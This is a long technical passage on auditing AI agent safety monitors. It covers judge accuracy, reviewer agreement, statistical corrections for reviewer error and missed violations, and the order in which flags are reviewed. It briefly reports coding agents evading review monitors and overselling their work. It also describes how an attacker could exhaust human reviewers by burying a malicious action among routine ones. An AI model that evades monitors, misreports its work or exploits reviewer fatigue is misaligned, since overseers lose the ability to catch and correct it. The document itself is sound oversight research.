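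The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. These rates may well be too low, because the researchers concentrated on removing false positives and found it hard to detect omissions, such as an agent never starting a required review. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules that agents could break.

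In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automated gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Yet the model judge behind the gate had written 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts across a set of 220 conversations. The grading form had only three headings, "intent", "brand voice" and "personalization", and the judge put 113 of the 114 notes under "brand voice". The gate did not use these scores, because its developers had set it to respond only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A form for grading agent actions therefore needs a heading for every kind of violation that matters, and somebody has to confirm that a bad grade affects the final label.

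Long transcripts are also hard to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared several models' verdicts on 200 coding-agent runs with the majority label from three human annotators. The models agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They agreed least on whether the agent had followed its instructions, a judgment that requires tracking every action in the log.

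A grader also needs the user's request. For *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional penetration testers, who attack clients' systems with permission, labeled 4,897 tool calls by AI agents and judged 7.7% of them to be outside the agreed scope. Models that saw only a general policy and the proposed call missed nearly all of these violations. With more context, the best model reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.66. Agreement among the experts corresponded to an F1 of 0.78.

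A judge's rate of agreement with one person can understate its accuracy, because people disagree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe. The two people in a pair gave the same label 80.0% of the time, and a GPT-5.4 judge matched an individual annotator 78.1% of the time. When both annotators agreed, the judge matched them in 85.2% of cases. Reporting only the 78.1% would count some disagreements between annotators as the judge's errors.

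### Why trained reviewers disagree

Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is when violations are rare. Two reviewers who each label everything "safe" agree perfectly and find nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a separate check by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the model's scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. Given how often each reported a defect, chance would produce 74% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61.

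In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had caught a real defect that the other had missed, so their standards were mostly the same. A second reader works well for this kind of disagreement, provided that a violation found by either reader is checked again.

Reviewers who see the same facts can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, choosing mostly hard cases such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Language models then labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among three or more reviewers, was 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's for 74% of the actions.

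Turan compared models, not human reviewers, and gave them different attitudes to risk, so 0.52 does not estimate how often people disagree. The expert human penetration testers in *ScopeJudge* reached 0.64. Turan's experiment does show that attitude to risk alone can nearly double the number of "safe" labels. Adding reviewers would not settle such a difference, because the organisation has to choose how much risk it accepts and write that down.

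### Written criteria, double review and adjudication

Criteria work best when they are specific enough to decide actual cases. For record 88214, a usable rule might be: "Deleting files on a shared server requires the owner's permission. A backup affects the severity but not the label." The criteria should also distinguish poor work from dangerous work. The rubric in *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, counts an action as unsafe only if the agent contributed to the harm, not merely because a better action existed. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, gives incomplete and misdirected actions a separate label unless they are unsafe.

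That study also shows how to keep two reviewers' opinions independent. Its two experts saw the instruction, the history and the agent's output, but not the model's name, the automated scores or each other's answers. Hiding the scores matters because a flag can sway a reviewer. The experts could mark a case as uncertain, and the researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled any cases. If the reviewers had talked first, their agreement would be higher but less useful for estimating their error rates.

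Content moderation teams, which decide whether posts break a platform's rules, commonly follow detailed written policies, have a second reviewer check a sample of decisions, and pass difficult cases to specialists. Users' appeals provide a further check. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) gives figures for a similar task, in which annotators decided whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse requests that involved images. Two annotators agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels, or 85.5%. Adjudicators made the final decision on the 4,032 disagreements and on 932 cases where the annotators agreed but an independent model disagreed with them. Those 932 cases added 23% to the adjudicators' work and gave them a chance to catch mistakes that both annotators had made, which double review alone would miss.

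If readers disagree at a similar rate, the 270 cleared flags sampled in the previous section would need 540 readings and about 39 adjudications. The adjudicator should write down the reason for each decision. If the criteria did not cover the case, the reason becomes a new rule. The label should include the version of the criteria in force at the time.

The original labels should stay in the record next to the final one, because engineers need them to estimate how often reviewers err. Some cases will remain unclear even after adjudication. Engineers can reasonably leave these out of training, but leaving them out of tests would make the monitor look better than it is, because such cases will still occur in use.

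### Correcting a rate for reviewer error

Even careful reviewers mislabel some actions, and this distorts the violation rate they report. Two numbers describe their errors. Sensitivity is the share of violations that reviewers label as violations, and specificity is the share of other actions that they label as acceptable. If π is the true rate of violations and p is the rate that reviewers report, then p consists of the violations they caught plus the acceptable actions they mislabelled:

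p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

p = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for π gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose that reviewers label 5% of actions as violations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The estimated true violation rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.78, or 3.8%.

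In a set of 10,000 actions, this means about 385 true violations. Reviewers catch 308 of them and mislabel 192 of the 9,615 acceptable actions, for a total of 500 labeled violations. The correction fixes the rate but doesn't show which 192 of the 500 labels, or 38%, are wrong. Engineers would do well to have another reviewer check all 500 before training a monitor on them, which takes far less work than rereading the other 9,500 actions.

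The estimate also has a margin of error, partly because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Reviewers have to label some actions whose correct label is already known, usually from adjudication. If n is the number of actions reviewed, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known violations and known acceptable actions, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + π² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

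With 2,000 reviewed actions, 100 known violations and 500 known acceptable actions, the 95% interval around 3.8% runs from about 1.9% to 5.8%. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so the best way to narrow the interval in this case is to test reviewers on more known acceptable actions.

The formula fails most obviously when the reviewers do no better than chance, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in either number produce large changes in the estimate.

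The formula also assumes that the error rates measured on the known cases apply to all the others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then applies these rates to 65,704 pairs and states the assumption. An operator who measured sensitivity with planted, clearly dangerous commands would probably overestimate it for real violations, many of which depend on an ambiguous request. The operator would also overestimate it if the adjudicators tended to miss the same violations as the reviewers.

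Reviewer error distorts comparisons between agents even more easily. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested model judges on the answers of two other models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 when it graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded the other's. For those questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models identified the wrong model as better, with high confidence. An operator who compares two agents, or the same agent before and after an update, should therefore measure reviewer error separately for each.

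Rare violations are the hardest case. If reviewers report none, the formula gives zero or a negative number, as Zhang and colleagues point out for the ordering agent whose gate flagged nothing. A reported rate above zero can be just as uninformative. Among the 98,000 unflagged actions in the running example, 80 are violations, or 0.08%. Reviewers with the error rates above would catch 64 of these and mislabel about 1,958 acceptable actions, for a reported rate of 2.06%. With a specificity of exactly 0.98, the formula recovers the true 0.08%. If the operator had measured specificity as 0.985, the estimate would be 0.72%, about nine times too high, and at 0.975 it would be negative. For unflagged actions, a second review of every reported violation therefore helps much more than any later correction.

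## Choosing which flagged actions to review

Careful review is slow, so few organisations can review everything their monitors flag. In the running example, the second check cleared 1,800 flagged actions, and the organisation has time to review 600 of them.

Which 600 actions are best to review depends on the purpose. Some reviews let somebody undo a violation before it does more damage, while others mainly supply labels for improving or measuring the monitor. Facebook's moderation system, described in *QUEST* (2021), has the same conflict on a much larger scale, because the company has to divide its reviewers' time between enforcing the rules and labelling posts to train models.

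### Five orders of review

| Order | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | Finding many violations quickly | Makes violations look more common than they are |
| Greatest possible harm first | Limiting damage that somebody can still undo | Seldom reaches minor violations |
| Least certain first | Improving the monitor near its threshold | Wastes time on cases that reviewers can't settle either |
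| Likely false alarms first | Finding out what causes needless flags | Leaves violations until last |
| Random | Estimating how common violations are | Finds few violations |

The simplest rule is to review the highest-scoring actions first. It works less well when an agent repeats one mistake fifty times, because the fifty commands get nearly the same score and could take up a morning of review. Reviewers can instead take one or two actions from each task, as long as they pick them at random and record the probability of picking each one.

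An action with a high score is probably a violation, but it may be a trivial one. Meta (2024) orders posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break the rules. Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless. Meta says many of their decisions did little to improve its technology, though it gives no figures.

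For agents, a rough equivalent is the monitor's score multiplied by a severity grade. On Anthropic's severity scale, deleting production data would be graded 7, so a deletion the monitor scored at 0.6 would rank at 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. It would come ahead of any overwritten scratch file, which would be graded 0 and so rank at 0 whatever its score.

Reviewers should look early at cases that delay could make worse. A leaked access token stays dangerous until somebody revokes it, and a deletion is reversible only until the backup expires. For other cases, waiting can be better. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) gives the example of a platform that can review only one video per period. Instead of reviewing each new video immediately, the platform may do better to wait one period, see which videos are spreading, and skip the others.

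Another rule is to start with the cases where the monitor is least certain. The reasoning is that a review helps most where it is most likely to change the decision. *PairAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to guide human review, uses this rule as its baseline. It defines uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, so with two classes, uncertainty is highest at a score of 0.5.

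Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that this reasoning holds when actual harm varies around expected harm by the same amount for every type of post. If one type looks harmless on average but includes a few terrible cases, reviewers may gain more from reading that type than borderline posts of a predictable type. For coding agents, one example is the command `make clean`, which is harmless in most projects but destructive in a few.

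Some cases also stay uncertain after review. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) warns that investigators waste time on cases where more labels cannot reduce the uncertainty, for instance because the investigators disagree. Vague requests such as "clean up the PR" can produce such cases.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post to reviewers only if the expected benefit outweighs the harm from lengthening the queue, so it sends fewer posts at busy times. It also keeps a separate queue, limited to one post at a time, for posts whose labels would most improve later decisions. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, and the limit keeps them from crowding out other posts.

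### Evidence from card fraud

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these orders on 12 million real transactions, covering 60 days, from the payments company Worldline. About 0.2% were fraudulent. Each day, a model chose 100 transactions for investigators to label, then learned from the labels before scoring the next day's transactions. This is called active learning, because the model helps choose its own training examples.

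The baseline strategy was to choose the 100 transactions with the highest risk scores. Other strategies replaced 5 of these with random transactions or with transactions that scored near 0.5. Including random transactions made the results significantly worse, and including those that scored near 0.5 did not improve on the baseline.

The share of fraud at each score helps explain this. Only 0.13% of all cards in the data were fraudulent, but the share was 23.3% for scores above 0.95 and 61.9% for scores above 0.99. Between 0.49 and 0.51 it was 0.35%. Investigators would therefore need fewer than two reviews on average to find a fraud among scores above 0.99, but about 286 among scores near 0.5. A score of 0.5 meant far less than an even chance of fraud, partly because the researchers had balanced the two classes before training the model.

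The most successful strategy kept all 100 high-risk reviews and added 1,000 random transactions to the training data, labelled "genuine" without checking them. This raised precision among the top 100 by 5.84%. Investigators had seen only suspicious transactions, so the model lacked examples of ordinary ones. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, only about 2 of the 1,000 unchecked labels would be wrong.

An engineer could copy this trick by labeling unflagged agent actions as non-violations without reviewing them. In the running example, 0.08% of unflagged actions are violations, so about one in 1,000 assumed labels would be wrong. Doing the same with cleared flags is much riskier, because about 33 labels in 1,000 would be wrong, and each would train the monitor to ignore a violation it had caught. Assumed labels also can't help estimate how many violations the monitor misses, because they assume it missed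 none.

*Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (Marfaing and Garcia, 2018) reports a similar result on a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent. Reviewing the riskiest transactions first uncovered more fraud than reviewing uncertain or random ones. Using other strategies for the first 100 reviews and then switching to the riskiest transactions did not help find more fraud later.

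Marfaing and Garcia scored each strategy by the number of frauds found, which suits a bank that needs a person to confirm every fraud. This measure favours reviewing the riskiest transactions. When Carcillo and colleagues measured how well the model ranked all transactions, a wider range of strategies beat the baseline. Neither study tested how well each strategy estimates the total amount of fraud, and reviewing only the highest-scoring transactions gives a poor estimate.

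### Keeping part of the budget for a random draw

Suppose the organisation spends 450 of its 600 reviews on the highest-scoring cleared flags and finds 36 violations, a rate of 8%. Applying that rate to all 1,800 cleared flags would give an estimate of 144 violations. The true number is 60, because the other 1,350 flags contain only 24, a rate of 1.8%.

The organisation can avoid this mistake by drawing its remaining 150 reviews at random from the other 1,350. Each of those flags then has a chance of 150/1,350, or one in nine, of being reviewed. A violation found in the draw therefore gets a weight of 9, while a violation in the top 450 gets a weight of 1 because its selection was certain:

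estimated violations = 36 + 9 × (violations found in the random draw)

Each of the 24 remaining violations adds 9 to the estimate one time in nine and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate therefore averages 36 + 24 = 60, the correct number. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The estimate covers only cleared flags, because the 98,000 unflagged actions could not be selected.

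The estimate is right on average, but a single draw can be wrong. A draw with two violations would give an estimate of 54, and one with three would give 63. About 6% of draws would contain no violations and give 36. The table compares this plan with two simpler ones.

| Plan | Violations found, on average | Average estimate (truth: 60) | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 450 only, rate applied to all | 36 | 144 | 0 |
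| Top 450 plus 150 at random | 39 | 60 | 14 |
| 600 at random | 20 | 60 | 11 |

The plan with 150 random reviews finds almost twice as many violations as the fully random plan, and its estimate is only slightly less precise. That is probably a good trade for most organisations. Pooling the results of four similar periods would halve the relative error.

The weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers mislabel 2% of acceptable actions as violations, they will add about three false violations to the random draw, which will raise the estimate by about 27. Second reviews of reported violations are therefore especially important here.

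The draw also shows whether the monitor's score is useful for choosing which flags to review. In this example it is, since violations are more than four times as common in the top 450 as among the rest. Some real monitors rank their flags much less accurately.

### Ranking likely false alarms without labels

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a way to find false alarms when nobody has labelled any of the flags. They tested it on monitors that flag whole runs of an agent rather than single actions. In four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39.4% to 57.9% of the flagged runs were safe. Safe and unsafe runs got similar scores, so no threshold could separate them cleanly.

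The method needs a pool of unlabelled flagged runs and a few unflagged runs (40 in the main tests) that somebody has checked and found safe. This is positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model uses known examples of one class to find more of them in an unlabelled mixture. Here, the "positive" class is safe runs, and the mixture is the flagged runs.

Because the monitor passed the known safe runs, they are a poor guide to the safe runs hidden among those it flagged. A run that passed might consist of reading files and running tests, while a false alarm might be a deletion that the user had explicitly requested. A model trained only to tell the known safe runs from the flagged ones would learn what triggers the monitor and reproduce its mistakes.

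Yan and colleagues try to avoid this in four steps:

1. They train a simple classifier to tell the known safe runs from the flagged runs, using the monitor's internal numerical representation of each run. The classifier's boundary separates what the monitor passes from what it flags, which is different from separating safe from unsafe. For each safe run, they calculate a nearby point on this boundary, as a stand-in for a safe run that the monitor might almost have flagged. A stand-in gets less weight if it is far from the original.
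2. They train a ranking model to score the adjusted safe runs above the flagged ones. Flagged runs that look like false alarms count for less in this training, so the model does not push them to the bottom of the list.
3. Models that start from different random settings rank the flags differently. The researchers therefore train three, take each flag's median rank, and train a final model partly to reproduce that order.
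4. They adjust the final order using similarities between the flagged runs and groups of known safe runs, and relations among the flagged runs themselves. The adjustment is larger for flags on which they expect the three models to agree.

The main test had 510 flagged runs, 239 of them false alarms, and allowed 27 reviews. A larger test had 4,054 flagged runs, 638 of them false alarms, and allowed about 203 reviews (5% of the runs). The chance figures below follow from the share of false alarms in each test.

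| Order of review | False alarms found in 27 reviews | False alarms found in about 203 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 12.6 | 32 |
| Monitor's own score, least suspicious first | 12 | 34 |
| A language model's judgement of each run | 18 | Not reported |
| Best earlier positive-unlabelled method | 17 | 66 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 94 |

The new method found about a third more false alarms than the best earlier one in the main test and 42% more in the larger test. It used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so a current large model might do considerably better. The method's advantage is concentrated at the top of the list. With 104 reviews in the main test, it found 65 false alarms, compared with about 49 expected by chance. Across the whole list, it ranked a random false alarm above a random genuine violation only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.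 The ranking is useful for setting priorities but far too weak to dismiss flags automatically, which Yan and colleagues do not propose.

The monitors' own scores did no better than chance in either test. With monitors like these, reviewing the highest-scoring actions first might find hardly more violations than reviewing a random sample. This approach worked in card fraud, but it depended on a model that ranked fraud well. Before relying on it, an operator should use its own random sample to check whether its monitor ranks violations well.

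The method is also less useful when false alarms are very common. Among the 1,800 cleared flags in the running example, 1,740 are false alarms, so reviewing 27 at random would find about 26 of them. The method could help more with the 200 blocked actions, of which 140 are false alarms that may have interrupted somebody's work. For cleared flags, an operator might do better to start from the bottom of the list, where the violations should be, although Yan and colleagues report only the false alarms found at the top. In either case, the operator needs access to the monitor's internal representations, which a company that rents its monitor may not have.

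### How much a reviewer can handle

Reviewers get tired, as the testers in Anthropic's study did in long sessions, so sending them more actions can make their reviews worse. Turan simulated how this could affect safety. A monitor scored the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others ran. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain capacity, C, and then got worse with each further review. For review number n, the chance of catching a dangerous action was

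max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and only 20% from the 65th on. Turan varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send for review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran if the reviewer saw everything |
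|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones run unseen, but sending too many exhausts the reviewer. An attacker could exploit that exhaustion by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In a second simulation, with a capacity of 25, the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and 50 routine actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the system sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

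Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and describes the result as a product of the model. The percentages are also high partly because the monitor performed badly on these mostly hard cases. The simulation shows that extra reviews could reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but operators cannot use it to determine how many reviews are too many.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a different curve, in which accuracy rises while the reviewer warms up, then falls. It bases the curve's shape on psychological research, but its reviewers are simulated too.

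Evidence from real reviewers is mixed. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine people in a public image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second, although all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks.

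Records from routine breast screening are harder to interpret. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people. The readers recalled women for further tests at a 2.3% higher rate in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Fewer recalls could mean more missed cancers or fewer false alarms. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, another study of breast screening, cites earlier work in which reading without interruptions reduced recalls without affecting the number of cancers found. Some apparent fatigue may therefore be a reviewer settling into a steady standard.

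An operator can measure whether its reviewers' accuracy changes over time by mixing in cases with known labels and comparing early answers with late ones. Mou and colleagues train a model to send cases to a person only while that person's recent answers have been reliable. This improved accuracy in their experiments, though the experts were simulated, some with accuracy curves taken from real annotators.

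Reviewers miss a larger share of violations when violations are rare, even when the reviewers are fresh. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials rather than 50%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. This is a reason not to give any reviewer a long run of likely false alarms. The effect could also make the estimate from the random draw of 150 too low, because fewer than 2% of those actions are violations and each one missed lowers the estimate by 9.

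The organisation can reduce both problems by shuffling the 600 selected actions before review. About 6% of the shuffled actions would be violations, and tiredness would affect high and low scores alike. If reviewers read the top 450 first and the random draw last, their late mistakes would all be on low-scoring actions and would distort the estimate for that group. Reviewers can still read urgent cases first, such as a deletion whose backup is about to expire.

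## Estimating what the monitor failed to flag

A random sample of the cleared flags can be used to estimate how many violations the second check let through, but not how many the monitor never flagged. In the running example, 80 of the 200 violations are among the 98,000 unflagged actions. Until someone reviews some of those actions, the monitor's recall is almost entirely unknown.

Reporting accuracy, the share of all actions that the monitor classified correctly, does not replace estimating how many violations it missed. The monitor in the example has an accuracy of 98%, because it flagged 120 violations and passed 97,920 harmless actions. But a monitor that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.8%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments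 from news sites. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

### Verification bias in medicine

Researchers face the same gap when they evaluate a medical screening test. Patients with an abnormal result usually go on to a biopsy or another definitive test, while most patients with a normal result do not. If researchers calculate the screening test's accuracy only from patients who had the definitive test, their estimate will be distorted. This distortion is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

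Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the correction with an invented screening programme of 500 patients. The last column below is the correction's estimate.

| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
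| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of the 55 cases, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) appears to be 91%. The correction assumes that patients without a biopsy have the disease as often as biopsied patients with the same imaging result. Under this assumption, there are about 67 cases among the abnormal results (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the normal ones (400 × 5/40). The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

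Researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 31 of 33 diagnostic studies of coronary artery disease and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

The correction also depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal result had found 2 cases instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with 1 case and 100% with none. A monitor's recall estimate is just as fragile, because it depends on the handful of violations that reviewers find among unflagged actions.

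### When adjustment works

Begg and Greenes' correction requires that, among patients with the same imaging result, the decision to do a biopsy was unrelated to whether the patient had the disease. If doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal images because they had worrying symptoms, those patients would be more likely to have the disease than the other 360, and the estimate of 50 missed cases would be too high.

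Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied the same difficulty in human decisions more generally. A judge who grants bail finds out whether the defendant commits another crime, but a judge who refuses it never learns what the defendant would have done. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, state the conditions for a valid adjustment formally. Let Y be the true label, D = 1 if somebody observed it, X the recorded features of the case, and U the features that influenced the decision but that nobody recorded. The conditions are:

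- D is independent of Y, given X and U.
- The probability that D = 1 is above zero for every combination of X and U.

An analyst can adjust only for the observed variables X, so the adjustment is valid if selection (D) is independent of the label (Y) given X. It generally fails if an unobserved variable U affects both selection and the label.

When reviewers label only flagged actions, the second condition fails. An unflagged action then has a selection probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for this because the inverse of zero is undefined. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that a model can only extrapolate to such cases, and may do so incorrectly.

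Reviewing a few unflagged actions does not help estimate how many violations the monitor missed if reviewers chose those actions based on context that nobody recorded. Suppose that reviewers in the running example read 50 unflagged actions because colleagues had complained about them, and 20 turned out to be violations. If nobody recorded the complaints, an analyst might treat the 50 as typical and conclude that 40% of the 98,000 unflagged actions, or 39,200, were violations, when the true number is 80.

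Unrecorded context can also corrupt a monitor trained on the labels. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram whether a patient would need a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed. Only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test had labels. Among those patients, the models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they did so only 38% to 48% of the time when predicting serious heart problems in the next 30 days, which is worse than chance. The two outcomes differ, which may explain part of the drop.

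Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose patients for the invasive test. A patient with a normal electrocardiogram is usually tested only if something else looks wrong, such as severe chest pain. Among tested patients, a normal electrocardiogram can therefore be associated with disease, and a model trained without data on symptoms learns to treat normal readings as a sign of danger. An agent monitor could make the same mistake with routine commands. If reviewers read an ordinary `git push` only after somebody complains, most of the labelled pushes may be violations, and a monitor trained on them would flag ordinary pushes.

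Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges and lets an algorithm pick more of them to detain until it is as strict as another judge. It then compares how often the remaining defendants reoffend with how often those released by the stricter judge do. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases. An operator can use a similar method by sending reviewers the actions that score between 0.3 and 0.5 when the threshold is 0.5. Reviewers would still miss violations that score below 0.3, so this cannot give the monitor's full recall.

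### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, so a reviewer was about 2.6 times as likely to find it in a flagged manual session. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

To compare the modes across all sessions, an analyst also needs to know how many sessions the pipeline flags in each mode and what share of the harmful ones it catches:

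rate of harm = (share of flagged sessions with harm × share of sessions flagged) / pipeline's recall

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both flagged and harmful. Dividing it by the pipeline's recall accounts for the harmful sessions the pipeline missed. In the table below, only the 6.3% and 2.4% figures come from Anthropic. The others are invented to show how unequal flagging could reverse the result.

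| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 (1%) | 3,000 (3%) |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Pipeline's recall | 90% | 50% |
| All sessions with such harm | 70 | 144 |

Here auto mode has twice as many harmful sessions, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions are harmful. Unequal flagging alone would reverse the order if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often. It might well flag them more often, because an agent in auto mode works longer without interruption and so has more chances to set off a flag. But it could also flag them less often, in which case the true gap would be wider than the published one.

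Users also choose which mode to use, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems manually. Manual sessions may therefore involve riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers is better evidence that auto mode stops more of the clearly dangerous commands, because it tested people and the classifier on the same commands and did not depend on flags. The flagged sessions fit that conclusion but could not establish it alone. Comparing flag rates for both modes and auditing a random sample of unflagged sessions in each would show whether auto mode also leads to less harm in ordinary use.

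### Auditing unflagged actions at random

In a random audit, the operator sets the selection probabilities, so nobody has to guess why some actions have labels and others do not. Let π be the probability that an action was selected, and let y be 1 if it was a violation and 0 if it was not. The estimates are then:

estimated misses = sum of y/π over the audited actions

estimated recall = flagged violations / (flagged violations + estimated misses)

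The Horvitz–Thompson estimator also works for the unflagged actions. Suppose reviewers have time to audit 2,000 of the 98,000 unflagged actions. If they choose uniformly at random, each action has a 1 in 49 chance of selection, so each violation found counts as 49 in the estimate. On average they would find only 1.6 violations, and about one such sample in five would contain none.

The monitor's scores can help direct the audits. Suppose that 8,000 of the unflagged actions scored just below the threshold and include 60 of the 80 misses, and that the other 90,000 include the remaining 20. The table compares a uniform draw with two ways of dividing the 2,000 audits between these groups.

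| Audits near the threshold / elsewhere | Violations found, on average | Weight of each violation found | Standard error of the estimate (truth: 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 / 1,837 (uniform, on average) | 1.6 | 49 / 49 | 62 |
| 1,600 / 400 | 12 | 5 / 225 | 69 |
| 680 / 1,320 | 5 | 12 / 68 | 45 |

To get the standard error of a divided sample, an analyst computes the variance for each group and takes the square root of the total. For a group of N actions, of which a share p are violations and n are audited, the variance is

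N² × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N)

Putting 1,600 audits near the threshold finds the most violations but gives the worst estimate of the three. About 91% of such samples include none of the 20 violations in the larger group and give an estimate near 60. In the other 9%, each violation found in that group adds 225 to the estimate. When reviewers find no violations in the larger group, it also adds nothing to the variance calculated from the sample, so the estimate looks more precise than it is.

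Dividing the 2,000 audits into 680 and 1,320 gives the smallest error possible with these two groups. This follows a standard rule of dividing audits in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)). That product is about 690 for the group near the threshold and 1,342 for the rest, so the smaller group gets 34% of the audits. This division is better for measuring recall, but an operator who mainly wants training examples should prefer the 1,600/400 division.

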